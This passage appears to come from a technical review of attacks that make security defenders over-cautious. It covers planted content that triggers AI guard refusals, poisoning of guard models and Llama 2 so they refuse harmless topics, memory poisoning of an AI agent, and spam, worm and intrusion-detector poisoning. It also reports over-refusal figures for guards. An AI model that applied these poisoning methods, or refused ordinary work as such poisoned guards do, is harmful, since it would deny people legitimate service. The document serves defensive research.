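Zhou and colleagues' results also support tracing inputs that come from sources other than the user. In the system of several agents, text planted in a tool's output made the guard write 9.7 times as much on average, compared with 1.6 times for text in the user's own instructions. When agents shared one guard, a single planted document made the others wait about two minutes, which delayed people who had never opened it.

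### When refusals start to change the defender

Except for the attacks on fine-tuning, these attacks don't change the guard, so the harm ends once someone removes the planted content. They create a learning problem only if their effects persist, which can happen when refusals become training examples, count towards penalties or lead someone to tighten the settings. Annoyed owners may also switch the guard off.

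Some services already respond to a user's record. Anthropic, for example, may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. Suppose a user uploads an altered picture and asks five questions about it, and the guard refuses four. If the service counts those refusals as violations, it may tighten that user's filter, which would then refuse harmless requests unrelated to the picture. If these new refusals also count as violations, the tightening can continue after the picture is gone. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens in a real service. An assessor should check whether refusals caused by a file or web page count the same as refusals caused by the user's own words.

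Penalties can also spread to other people. Anthropic's warnings to customers who build software on its models depend on violations across the customer's entire account. OpenAI may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, unless the organisation has given each user a separate identifier. Without these identifiers, one hostile customer of a small software company could cause all the others to lose access.

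People can also make a defender more cautious without setting off an alarm, by showing that it misses something. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Amazon report was genuine, but a hostile party could try to make a defender too cautious by publicising bypasses that look alarming and do little harm. The inventory should therefore include people who report weaknesses.

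### Limiting the harm from a wrong refusal

A service can add a second guard and refuse a request only when both flag it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, pictures prepared for one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time, so this rule would have cut wrongful refusals from about 80% to below 4%. The second guard needs a different design, because Shi and colleagues attribute the low figure to the guards' different components for processing images. By contrast, the strings that Zhang and colleagues prepared for Llama Guard 3 still worked 66% of the time on its predecessor. An attacker who knows both guards might also prepare a picture that fools both, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

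Requiring agreement also lets more real attacks through. If each guard catches 90% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will catch only 81%. A service might let one guard trigger a mild response and require two for a severe one. Extra checks also take computing time, and they add little protection if they share a weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested a desktop agent whose guard checked each action in three ways. All three checks read the same planted text, and together they took 179 seconds instead of 12. However, the researchers also had to force the guard to write past its normal stopping point.

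A guard's mistakes do less damage if someone can undo its response. When a check on a Fable model blocks a request, Anthropic's apps usually pass the request to a less capable model, tell the user and let them switch back. But if the material that caused the block is still in the conversation, switching back may cause another block. To undo the response, the service must find and remove that material, as Frichette advises for the test string. An attacker can still do harm by forcing the switch, because the weaker model can't do some tasks.

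A defender can also justify using a milder response more often. By the C/L rule, reducing C from 1 to 0.2 while L stays at 20 lowers the threshold from 5% to 1%. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model. It deliberately started with this broad version because misuse could cause catastrophic harm, but the restriction affected many people with ordinary health questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier later reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing.

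A service should penalize an account only after several alarms with separate causes. Counting alarms is not enough, because one altered picture can set off an alarm every time its owner asks about it, so ten refusals over the same file are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. This rule gives real abusers more room, since they can put a harmful request in a file and claim that somebody else wrote it. The service can limit that by continuing to block the requests while it waits for more evidence against the account.

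Separate identifiers for each user also help. OpenAI recommends them because they make it less likely that one person's misuse disrupts an entire organisation. They don't help a user whose alarms came from planted content. If OpenAI treats those alarms as a high-confidence violation involving GPT-5, it blocks that user's identifier from its models and currently cannot unblock it.

An appeal can correct such mistakes only if users know that the service has restricted them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades requests over national security concerns. The reviewer also needs enough detail to find the cause. When OpenAI repeatedly blocks someone's harmless requests, it asks them to send the exact message, the time, the model and the request number. If an attacker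 planted the content that caused the block, a copy of the file or the address of the web page would be at least as useful.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many people a service has wrongly blocked. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans. The error rate among the other bans could be much lower, if most of those users knew they had broken the rules, or higher, if many innocent people left without appealing. Appeals supply labels only for people who complain, so a defender also needs to release some blocked cases at random, as a later section explains.

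Appeals can also be slow, and Anthropic has warned of longer waits when a product launch brings in more email. An attacker could cause such a delay deliberately. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that attackers can flood the systems people use to supervise AI. An attacker who can get thousands of innocent users blocked may not need to do that, because the victims' appeals will fill the queue.

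Finally, a designer should measure false positives both on ordinary inputs and under attack, because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. The pictures that Shi and colleagues used caused almost no refusals until the researchers altered them. The ordinary test should include both everyday requests and harmless requests that sound suspicious. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two text guards on both kinds in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests, but also 13% of everyday harmless requests and 78% of those chosen to look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 81 of the harmful requests, but it wrongly blocked only about 1% of the everyday requests and 10% of the suspicious-looking ones.

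The same study shows how a perfect false positive rate can mislead. When the researchers put the requests into images, neither guard blocked any of them, harmful or harmless, because neither could read images. The main model often refused the harmful requests itself, which made the guards look effective. The researchers could tell which had refused because a guard's block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, which is easy to count. A designer who finds too many wrongful refusals should count the guard's blocks before changing anything, since relaxing the guard won't help if the main model is refusing.

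## Keeping staged alarms out of the training data

If a defender retrains on the cases that set off its alarms, a staged alarm can affect its rule long after someone removes the planted material. Checking the labels keeps harmless cases from entering the training data as attacks, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using correctly labeled cases. The attacker can send something that really is hostile, and training on it can still teach the defender to block legitimate activity.

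### How a correct label teaches a false lesson

Suppose a spammer fills an advertisement with the names of a company's suppliers. The company correctly labels the message as spam, but the label covers the whole message and doesn't identify which words made it spam. A filter that learns from word counts will treat the supplier names as signs of spam too, and may start to filter out the suppliers' own mail. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song on filters for computer worms, uses the word "delusive" for an adversary whose examples are all correctly labeled but contain misleading features.

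At the time, this looked like a minor problem for spam filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published evidence and described one study of attempts to turn innocent words into signs of spam. In that 2004 study, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

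Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed how much damage a small number of messages could do to SpamBayes. The filter gives each word *w* a raw score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}.$$

Here *s* is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word seen only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one seen only in spam scores 1.

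As an illustration, take 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a customer's name that appears in five of the legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. An attacker now sends 101 spam messages containing the name, and the filter retrains. The score becomes

$$\frac{101/5101}{101/5101 + 5/5000} \approx 0.95.$$

SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, so that one or two messages can't determine a word's score. Once a word has appeared 106 times, this correction has almost no effect.

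A common word's score is much harder to shift. If a word appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, the same 101 messages raise its score only from 0.17 to 0.19. The attack therefore works best on rarer words such as names, products and technical terms, which often distinguish one legitimate message from another. SpamBayes also classifies each message using at most 150 of its words, those with the most extreme scores, so words that the attack has pushed close to 1 are likely to be among them.

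The attackers in the experiments could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always learned their messages as spam. In the broad version of the attack, each message contained a whole dictionary, so the attacker didn't have to guess anyone's vocabulary. The more damaging of two realistic dictionaries held 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. When such messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

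That 1% is a share of messages, which understates the size of the attack. When dictionary messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original messages combined. Capping the number of words the filter learns from each message would have made this version of the attack harder, though an attacker could respond with smaller, better-chosen word lists.

In the targeted version, the attacker guesses some of the words in a message that the victim is about to receive, such as a rival's bid, and sends spam containing those words instead of a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter still changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. Partial knowledge is enough because the spam scores of the guessed words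 rise much more than those of the other words fall.

### Worm filters that blocked real users

The attack on Autograph described earlier had the same result, but there the defender mislabelled the examples because it mistook harmless requests from a suspicious machine for worm traffic. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, warned that such attacks make the system that writes blocking rules actively deny service to the network it protects.

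A defender can test each new rule against a store of normal traffic and discard any rule that would block it, but in 2007 the same two researchers designed attacks that got past this check. In experiments, the attacks made two newer rule-writing systems, Polygraph and Hamsa, block between 10% and 100% of requests to three popular websites.

Newsome and colleagues describe several weaknesses of such a store. If it is recent, the attacker may have put worm traffic into it, which would make a correct rule appear to block normal activity. Polygraph's designers proposed using older traffic for this reason. But an old store lacks any legitimate activity that began later, and a patient attacker can plant misleading features in it before even choosing a worm.

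The check also has to tolerate some errors. Polygraph accepted a rule if it blocked no more than a set percentage of the stored traffic, because a few odd samples made an error rate of zero unattainable. With a limit of 1%, a rule could pass even if it blocked every request of a kind that makes up 0.5% of traffic, and the people who depend on those requests would lose their service.

An attacker can still mislead a learner when the labels are correct and the store is clean. One of Polygraph's learners calculates how much more often each feature occurs in worms than in normal traffic, then multiplies the ratios as if the features were independent. Suppose ten features always occur together in one kind of legitimate request, which makes up 5% of traffic. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each feature now occurs in 30% of worm samples, six times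 its normal rate.

A legitimate request with all ten features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A worm with three of them scores 6³, or 216, multiplied by the ratio for the features it needs to function. If those occur in one normal request in 100,000, the worm's total is about 22 million. The legitimate request scores nearly three times as high as the worm, so no threshold can catch the worm without also blocking the request. Collecting more worm samples doesn't help, since they contain the same misleading features. Newsome and colleagues called this a correlated outlier attack.

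They recommended running suspect traffic against a copy of the vulnerable software to see which parts cause the break-in. A rule built only from those parts leaves out anything the attacker added to mislead the defender. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it is slower and harder to deploy than comparing text. Many defenders also have no equivalent test. A spam filter, for example, can't run an email to find out which words make it spam.

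### Poisoning current defenders

Modern guard models can be mistrained in the same way. When a new jailbreak (a request worded to get past the safeguards) defeats a guard, the Rapid Response method has a language model write variants of it and retrains the guard on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic's safeguards use this framework. They tested an open reconstruction of it, with Llama Guard 4 as the guard. Their attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change the harmless examples or the labels. Manipulated submissions made the model that writes the variants produce harmless requests, which the pipeline then labelled unsafe.

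With the variants, each submission became about three training examples, so 18 submissions were enough to poison 1% of a 6,000-example training set. After retraining, the guard flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects, it flagged an average of 78% of harmless questions, compared with about 5% for other subjects. Attacks on general traffic were less consistent, with reported figures ranging from 39% to 88%.

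Unlike the older evidence, this experiment shows that planted examples can make a recent guard over-cautious. It stopped once the guard had been retrained, so it did not test whether the false positives would survive later rounds of training or grow as the guard blocked more traffic.

Malware detectors have a related weakness because many learn from labels that other security products supply. Researchers often collect training examples from VirusTotal, which scans each submitted file with dozens of antivirus programs, and count a file as malicious if enough programs flag it. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, put small files that antivirus programs recognise as malicious into harmless Android apps, where the files never run. All 160 submitted apps were flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 programs. When the researchers repackaged over 20,000 apps without the extra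 file, no program flagged any of them.

Each app contained a known malicious file but did nothing harmful. Lan and colleagues then simulated what happens when detectors train on such apps, without adding more of them to public collections.

Language models can also learn to refuse chosen topics. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) took the examples that teach a model what to refuse and added refusals of harmless questions about a political party, an occupation or a demographic group. They paired many of these added refusals with answered questions about comparable groups, which kept the model's refusals narrow.

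| System | Target of the attack | Planted share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | All legitimate mail | 1% | 36% misclassified |
| Llama Guard 4 | Requests in one data format (JSON) | 1% | 100% flagged |
| Neural network for Android malware | All harmless apps | 1% | False positives rose from 2.1% to 2.8% |
| The same network | All harmless apps | 20% | False positives rose to 13.9% |
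| Five Android malware detectors | One popular app | 0.015% | App flagged in 80% to 100% of trials |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Chosen topics | 2% | 68% refused |

The rows measure different things, but within the Android study, degrading a detector for everyone took hundreds or thousands of planted apps, while getting one app flagged took five altered copies of it. Those copies barely changed the detectors' overall accuracy. The single-app results are for a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. At 0.1%, five copies had no effect on two of the five detectors, but the other three still flagged the app in 60% to 90% of trials.

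The learned refusals can also outlast some later training, so an owner can't assume that ordinary updates will remove them. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 examples about cricket. The refusals became less frequent, but after 150 passes through the data the model still refused 19% to 27% of questions on the targeted topics.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed judging each new message by its effect on the filter's errors. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter twice on a set of 20 messages, once with the new message added and once without it. It compares the two versions on 50 other messages, repeats this with five random samples, and discards the new message if it causes too many extra errors.

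The defence caught every dictionary message in the tests and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. The small training set helps because a single message has far more influence among 21 than among 10,000.

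This defense failed against targeted messages. They are meant to get a particular future message blocked, and because that message isn't in the test set, their measured effect looks like that of any other spam. A designer can reduce this problem by adding to the test set examples of every kind of legitimate activity that someone might want blocked, and by counting errors for each kind separately. For a company mailbox, these might include bids, invoices and job applications. This won't protect a single unusual message unlike any seen before.

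The test must also count how often the guard blocks harmless requests. In the Rapid Response experiments, training continued until the guard flagged at least 90% of held-out jailbreaks. The poisoned guards met that standard because a guard can catch jailbreaks and still block every question about law.

Ten training runs per example take little compute for a word-counting filter but are impractical for a model with 12 billion parameters. Retraining with and without all the examples from one source, such as a single submitter or data supplier, would take less compute. It would also reveal harm that many examples cause together but that is too small to detect in any one of them.

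### Re-fitting the thresholds

A designer could instead leave the planted messages in the data and move the thresholds. Poisoning raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If it raised all scores equally, their order would stay the same and new thresholds could still separate spam from legitimate mail.

Nelson and colleagues tested this by training SpamBayes on half the data and choosing new thresholds from its scores on the other half. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the data.

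The researchers tried two settings for choosing the thresholds and left others for later work. Neither setting separated spam from legitimate mail well enough. Users received their legitimate mail again, but they had to sort the unsure messages themselves, so they lost most of the filter's benefit. Re-fitting the thresholds may still be useful as an emergency measure when blocking a legitimate message is much worse than reading spam. However, it doesn't correct what the filter wrongly learned, and the attacker may be satisfied with an ineffective filter.

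### Screening and cleaning the data

A defender can try to recognise planted examples before training. Huang and colleagues had a language model inspect each submitted jailbreak. It missed 10.3% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. If each attempt has the same chance of getting through, an attacker who needs 18 successes would need about 175 attempts. The screen's main benefit may therefore be that the defender would find it hard to overlook the roughly 157 rejected submissions.

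Repairing the flagged submissions worked poorly. The cleaning step deleted everything in 35% of cases and left parts of the manipulation behind in 56%. Discarding the submissions would be safer.

Replacing the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist hidden instructions worked much better, cutting false positives on law questions from 98% to zero. However, the researchers used fixed attacks, and they warn that other teams have broken this model with attacks that adapt to it. The defense also works only against poison that enters through the generating model, so it would not have helped SpamBayes, where the planted messages did not enter that way.

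Other cleaning methods look for examples that seem unusual. One removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that poison conflicts with the rest of the data. When Al Mamun and colleagues deleted half of their training data this way, they removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. They suggest that the model could already refuse, so extra refusals were easy to learn.

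Lan and colleagues tried removing apps whose labels disagreed with those of the most similar apps. The altered copies of one app resemble each other and are all labeled "malicious", so each makes the others' labels look correct. At the 0.1% threshold, removing the mismatched apps stopped the attack on one detector, but it cut that detector's success at finding malware from 67% to below 20% even on unpoisoned data. At the 1% threshold, the attack still worked.

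*SAGE* (2026) finds that methods with no verified data to compare against tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisoned data. This can make a defender that is prone to over-caution even more cautious. In the earlier calculation, for example, if cleaning removes the five legitimate messages that contained the customer's name, the name's raw score rises from 0.95 to 1.

Methods that start from a verified set do better, although the set may need to be large. *SAGE* cites a method whose accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share of the data shrank from 20% to 0.5%. It also notes that investigations of past incidents produce confirmed examples of both clean and poisoned data, but existing defences keep only the clean ones. A team that has traced a staged alarm should keep the planted example, clearly labelled as planted, to help recognise similar ones.

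### Recording where examples came from

Provenance, the record of where an example came from and who has handled it since, can be used to detect tampering. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which each stage signs its output, and a single cryptographic fingerprint covers every example and label. Changing one label changes the fingerprint, and training stops. This protects well against an insider who edits the data after collection. It doesn't protect against examples that were already malicious when they arrived, such as an attacker's spam, because the pipeline signs them like any others.

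An example's origin can also show whether it is what it appears to be. Putting a file into an Android app breaks the original developer's digital signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate signatures. A detector's designer could use the same information to identify altered copies of known apps and require further evidence before training on them as malware. Criminals also alter popular apps, so this would delay training on some genuine malware.

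Most defenders cannot realistically exclude all untrusted sources, since attackers supply most examples of attacks. Newsome and colleagues recommend getting malicious samples from non-malicious sources, which today might mean hired testers. The testers' samples are not designed to mislead the defender, but they may lag behind what real attackers do.

A test on a different kind of system shows the harm that can result when trust depends only on the source. In *Utility Under Attack*, a developer's study of its own product, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded false statements in an AI agent's stored memory. These statements, 1.2% of the entries, cut the agent's accuracy on questions from 85% to 30%. A filter that inspected the content of new entries rejected none of 360 false ones, because a false statement can be worded just like a true one.

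Karunanidhi then made the agent prefer entries from trusted sources. The product's original setting had no measurable effect. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%, because the setting excluded those sources completely. The developer proposes limiting how much space untrusted entries can take up, but has not built this. These results concern an agent's memory, not training data, but a defender that discounts every outside example also risks ignoring correct ones.

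The record also has to preserve an example's source through the defender's own processing. In Rapid Response, the defender's language model writes the training examples as variants of submitted jailbreaks, so a careless team would record them all as internal and trustworthy. The record for each variant should identify who submitted the original jailbreak. Otherwise, the team can't find and remove all the examples that came from a hostile submitter.

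### Limiting each source's influence

Once the defender knows the sources, it can cap how much each one contributes. If a filter learns from at most five messages per sender, an attacker needs 21 senders to plant 101 messages. The cap is weaker when new identities are easy to get, so free email addresses should count for less than, say, paying customers with a long history. Variants of a submission should count toward the same cap as the original, or one submission can exceed the limit.

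Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) provide some mathematical support for such limits in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They consider a learner that updates after every example and an attacker who watches it and adapts. Each example has a fixed probability ε of being planted by the attacker, who must choose it from an allowed range. Under these assumptions, they calculate an upper bound on the average long-run harm that any attack strategy can cause.

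A simple case shows why the planted share matters. Suppose a system estimates how often an event occurs by averaging reports of 0 or 1, and the true rate is 1%. If 5% of reports are planted and all say 1, the estimate settles around

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595,$$

or about 6%. Clever timing can't raise the long-run average further, because the attacker controls only that share of reports. If a cap reduces the planted share to 1%, the estimate settles near 2%.

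Bose and colleagues also use their bound to choose how strongly to limit the effect of new data on the learner, which reduces accuracy somewhat when nobody is attacking. They worked out the method only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, so it offers no guarantee for a guard built on a language model. A cap may also fail to keep ε low if one attacker controls many sources.

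No published experiment appears to have tested a per-source cap against an attack designed to raise false positives, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Al Mamun and colleagues studied ten contributors who each trained a shared model on their own data and sent their changes to a central server. One hostile contributor made the model refuse about 59% of questions on the targeted topics. Methods that look for unusual contributions and limit their effect did not stop the attack.

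Caps make a broad attack harder, since it needs many examples, but they would probably do little against a targeted one. The five copies that got an Android app flagged would fit within almost any cap. For targeted attacks, a defender could require examples from several independent sources before it learns to block something that legitimate users also do. It could also add legitimate examples with the same features. In the SpamBayes calculation, 100 more legitimate messages containing the customer's name would bring its score down from 0.95 to about 0.49. A language model doesn't add up evidence so simply, so the designer would have to test whether adding legitimate examples works there too.

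Some poisoned data may get past every check. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 data defences, including one in which another model rewrote every example. The attack was not designed to cause false positives, but its success supports the paper's advice to audit the model after training as well. To detect over-caution, the audit can run the old and new versions on the same legitimate activity and compare their false positive rates for each kind of activity. If questions about law make up 0.5% of requests, a guard that starts blocking 98% of them raises the overall false positive rate by only about half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

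## Setting alarm thresholds when some alarms are staged

Even with clean training data, the defender still has to decide how many alerts should trigger a response. That number depends on how likely an intruder is given those alerts. The defender calculates this probability from estimates of how often intruders are present and how often alerts occur without an intruder, and staged alarms can distort both estimates.

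### From alerts to a belief

Galinkin and colleagues advise against a fixed limit on the number of alerts, because random variation will sometimes push the count over the limit and the defender will shut down a system that nobody has attacked. They instead set the threshold on μ, the probability that an intruder is present, and update μ as alerts arrive. The update formula printed in their paper integrates a probability distribution over its entire range, so it gives 1 regardless of the alerts. Ordinary Bayes' rule can replace it, using the same alert model.

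In that model, a machine without an intruder produces an alert with probability q in each time step, and a machine with one produces an alert with probability p + q − pq. It is easiest to work with odds, the probability that an intruder is present divided by the probability that none is. Each step with an alert multiplies the odds by (p + q − pq)/q. Each quiet step multiplies them by 1 − p, the chance that the detector would have overlooked an intruder. After k alerts in T steps,

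$$\text{odds} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\left(\frac{p+q-pq}{q}\right)^{k}(1-p)^{T-k}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a defender watches one machine for ten steps, with p = 0.3, q = 0.02 and a prior μ of 1%. The defender responds when the believed probability of an intrusion exceeds 5%, which is the C/L threshold when a response costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents. An alert multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 15.7, and a quiet step multiplies them by 0.7. One alert and nine quiet steps multiply the odds by 0.63, so the belief falls from 1% to 0.6%. It falls because an intruder would normally have caused about three alerts. Two alerts and eight quiet steps raise the belief to 12.6%, so the defender responds.

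If these values are right, the two-alert rule works well. It responds in 1.6% of the periods without an intruder and catches 87% of intruders within ten steps.

The result depends on the defender waiting for all ten steps before deciding. If it decided after every step, an alert on the first step would raise its belief to 13.7%, and it would respond at once. Without a response, the belief would take four quiet steps to fall back below 5%. An attacker therefore needs only one staged alarm to trigger a defender that decides after every step, but at least two to trigger one that waits. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

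### How the label changes the threshold

While the defender's estimates are correct, two staged alarms in one period are enough to trigger a response. Their lasting effect depends on how the defender records them. Recording them as attacks raises its estimate of μ, while recording them as noise raises its estimate of q. The table shows the defender's belief, after ten steps, that an intruder is present, first with the correct estimates and then with each kind of error.

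| Alerts in ten steps | Correct estimates (μ = 1%, q = 0.02) | Filed as attacks (μ = 10%) | Filed as noise (q = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 61% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 76% | 97% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.9% | 18% |

With the inflated μ, one alert triggers a response, and the defender responds in 18% of periods without an intruder, instead of 1.6%. With the inflated q, the defender needs four alerts before it responds. Once the staging stops and the true noise is back at 0.02, that rule misses 61% of intruders within ten steps, compared with 13% before.

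Both errors are expensive. Over 1,000 periods, 10 of them with an intruder, and with C = 1 and L = 20, the two-alert rule costs about 50 units in responses and losses, and the four-alert rule costs about 126. The one-alert rule costs about 195, nearly as much as the 200 units lost by never responding.

An attacker needs about as many staged alarms to make this defender over-cautious as to desensitise it. The effect depends on whether the defender files the alarms as attacks or as noise. Suppose the estimates come from 1,000 past periods, of which 10 had an intruder. If the attacker stages 134 alarms, two in each of 67 other periods, and the defender files them as attacks, μ rises to 7.7% and one alert is then enough. If the defender files staged alarms as noise, about 140 of them raise q to 0.034, and two alerts are no longer enough.

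An attacker may want either result, depending on whether they aim to disrupt a service or break in. They can influence the label, although they don't choose it directly. An alarm with convincing traces of a break-in is more likely to be labeled an attack, and one that resembles a faulty backup program is more likely to be labeled noise.

### How alarms get labelled in practice

Security teams have strong reasons to dismiss alarms as noise. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working security operations centre, where analysts review warnings from across a network, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* According to figures quoted in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business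 explanation.

When a rule causes too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced these exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain that nobody is given the task of removing an exclusion after someone has added it to deal with false alarms.

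Many exclusions are also easy to abuse. Of those that specify a file path, 64.1% would cover a program without special privileges if it had the right filename. The study suggests that a staged alarm classified as noise could weaken a defence for years, although people write these rules by hand and the study doesn't show that attackers caused any of them.

Some learned defenders do something similar automatically. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that stores harmless anomalies in a memory bank to quickly reduce later false alarms. In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) review a related method that treats any anomaly as normal once it has occurred often enough. An attacker would only need to repeat an anomaly for the method to accept it, and Zohrevand and Glässer warn that attackers can easily mislead the method.

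More detailed labels would reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues' three classes already separate failed hostile activity from activity that was never hostile. A staged alarm is closest to an attack attempt, since someone hostile caused it without getting in. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) goes further by labeling each harmless event that resembles an attack in its simulated data with a cause, such as a nightly backup, a service launch or an engineer handling an emergency. This lets the researchers trace every false positive to a cause. "Staged" could be another label in such a scheme, although an analyst would have to infer from evidence what is already known in a simulation.

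### Thresholds that follow the stakes

A fixed threshold works poorly when the damage from an attack varies over time. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, studied this for a water network, where false sensor readings do more harm when demand is high. In their model of a 24-hour game, the defender chooses its thresholds first, and the attacker, who knows them, picks the most damaging hour to start. A lower threshold detects the attack sooner but causes more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

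When each false alarm added 8 units to the defender's loss, the best fixed threshold detected an attack after six hours, and the total loss was 181.86. When the defender could change the threshold, with each change adding 10 units, the total loss fell to 138.88. The best schedule allowed a detection delay of 23 hours through the night and morning, one hour from hour 12 to hour 15, and three hours after that. The combined loss from false alarms and threshold changes rose from 83 units to about 100, but the damage from the worst attack fell from 99 units to 39.

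Each threshold change has a cost because someone has to reconfigure the detector. When that cost was 45 units or more, the best schedule kept one threshold all day.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses only when to attack and can't stage alarms. Even if the attacker could, a burst of staged alarms wouldn't change the threshold schedule, because it depends on expected damage and not on recent alerts. But an attacker who knows the schedule would stage alarms in the early afternoon, when the detector is most sensitive and an unnecessary shutdown would probably affect the most people. The designer should therefore let both C and L vary with the time of day. If an unnecessary shutdown and an attack each do four times as much harm at peak demand as at night, C/L is the same at both times, and so is the right threshold.

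Thresholds that follow recent data are easier to manipulate. Zohrevand and Glässer describe two effects, masking and swamping. In masking, an attacker gradually feeds in unusual values until the threshold has moved so far that a real attack looks normal and is missed. In swamping, extreme values shift the detector's baseline towards them, so ordinary events look abnormal and the defender becomes too cautious. An attacker can again cause either error through the same mechanism.

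### Limiting how far a detector can move

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved limits on this kind of manipulation for a simple detector. The detector represents each web request as a point and flags any request more than a distance r from a centre, which is the average of n recent normal requests. Each request it accepts shifts the centre slightly, so the detector can follow changes in normal traffic.

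An attacker who wants a particular harmful request to pass can send a series of requests that lie just inside the boundary in its direction. If the attacker controls all the traffic, each request moves the centre by r/n, and enough of them will move it any distance. If the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic, legitimate requests keep pulling the centre back. The average displacement, measured in multiples of r, then never exceeds

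$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by about 5% of the radius, however long the attack lasts.

This limit assumes that the detector goes on learning from all legitimate requests. In reality, as the centre moves, some of them fall outside the boundary and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the defender loads an earlier safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. The bound becomes

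$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, it rises only from 5.3% to 5.8% of the radius.

A test of the theory used recorded web traffic and an exploit against a Microsoft web server that required a displacement of 18% of the radius. The formula predicted a critical traffic share of 15.2%, and the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic but succeeded at 16%. For the other 19 exploits, the formula predicted critical shares between 5.5% and 15.1%, which would be hard to reach on a busy website but perhaps not on a quiet one.

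The proof assumes that legitimate traffic stays the same, but detectors are updated because it changes. The proof also covers an attack meant to get something harmful accepted, rather than one meant to cause over-caution. The bound still matters for over-caution because it limits how far the centre can move in any direction, and a small move can't leave much legitimate traffic outside the boundary.

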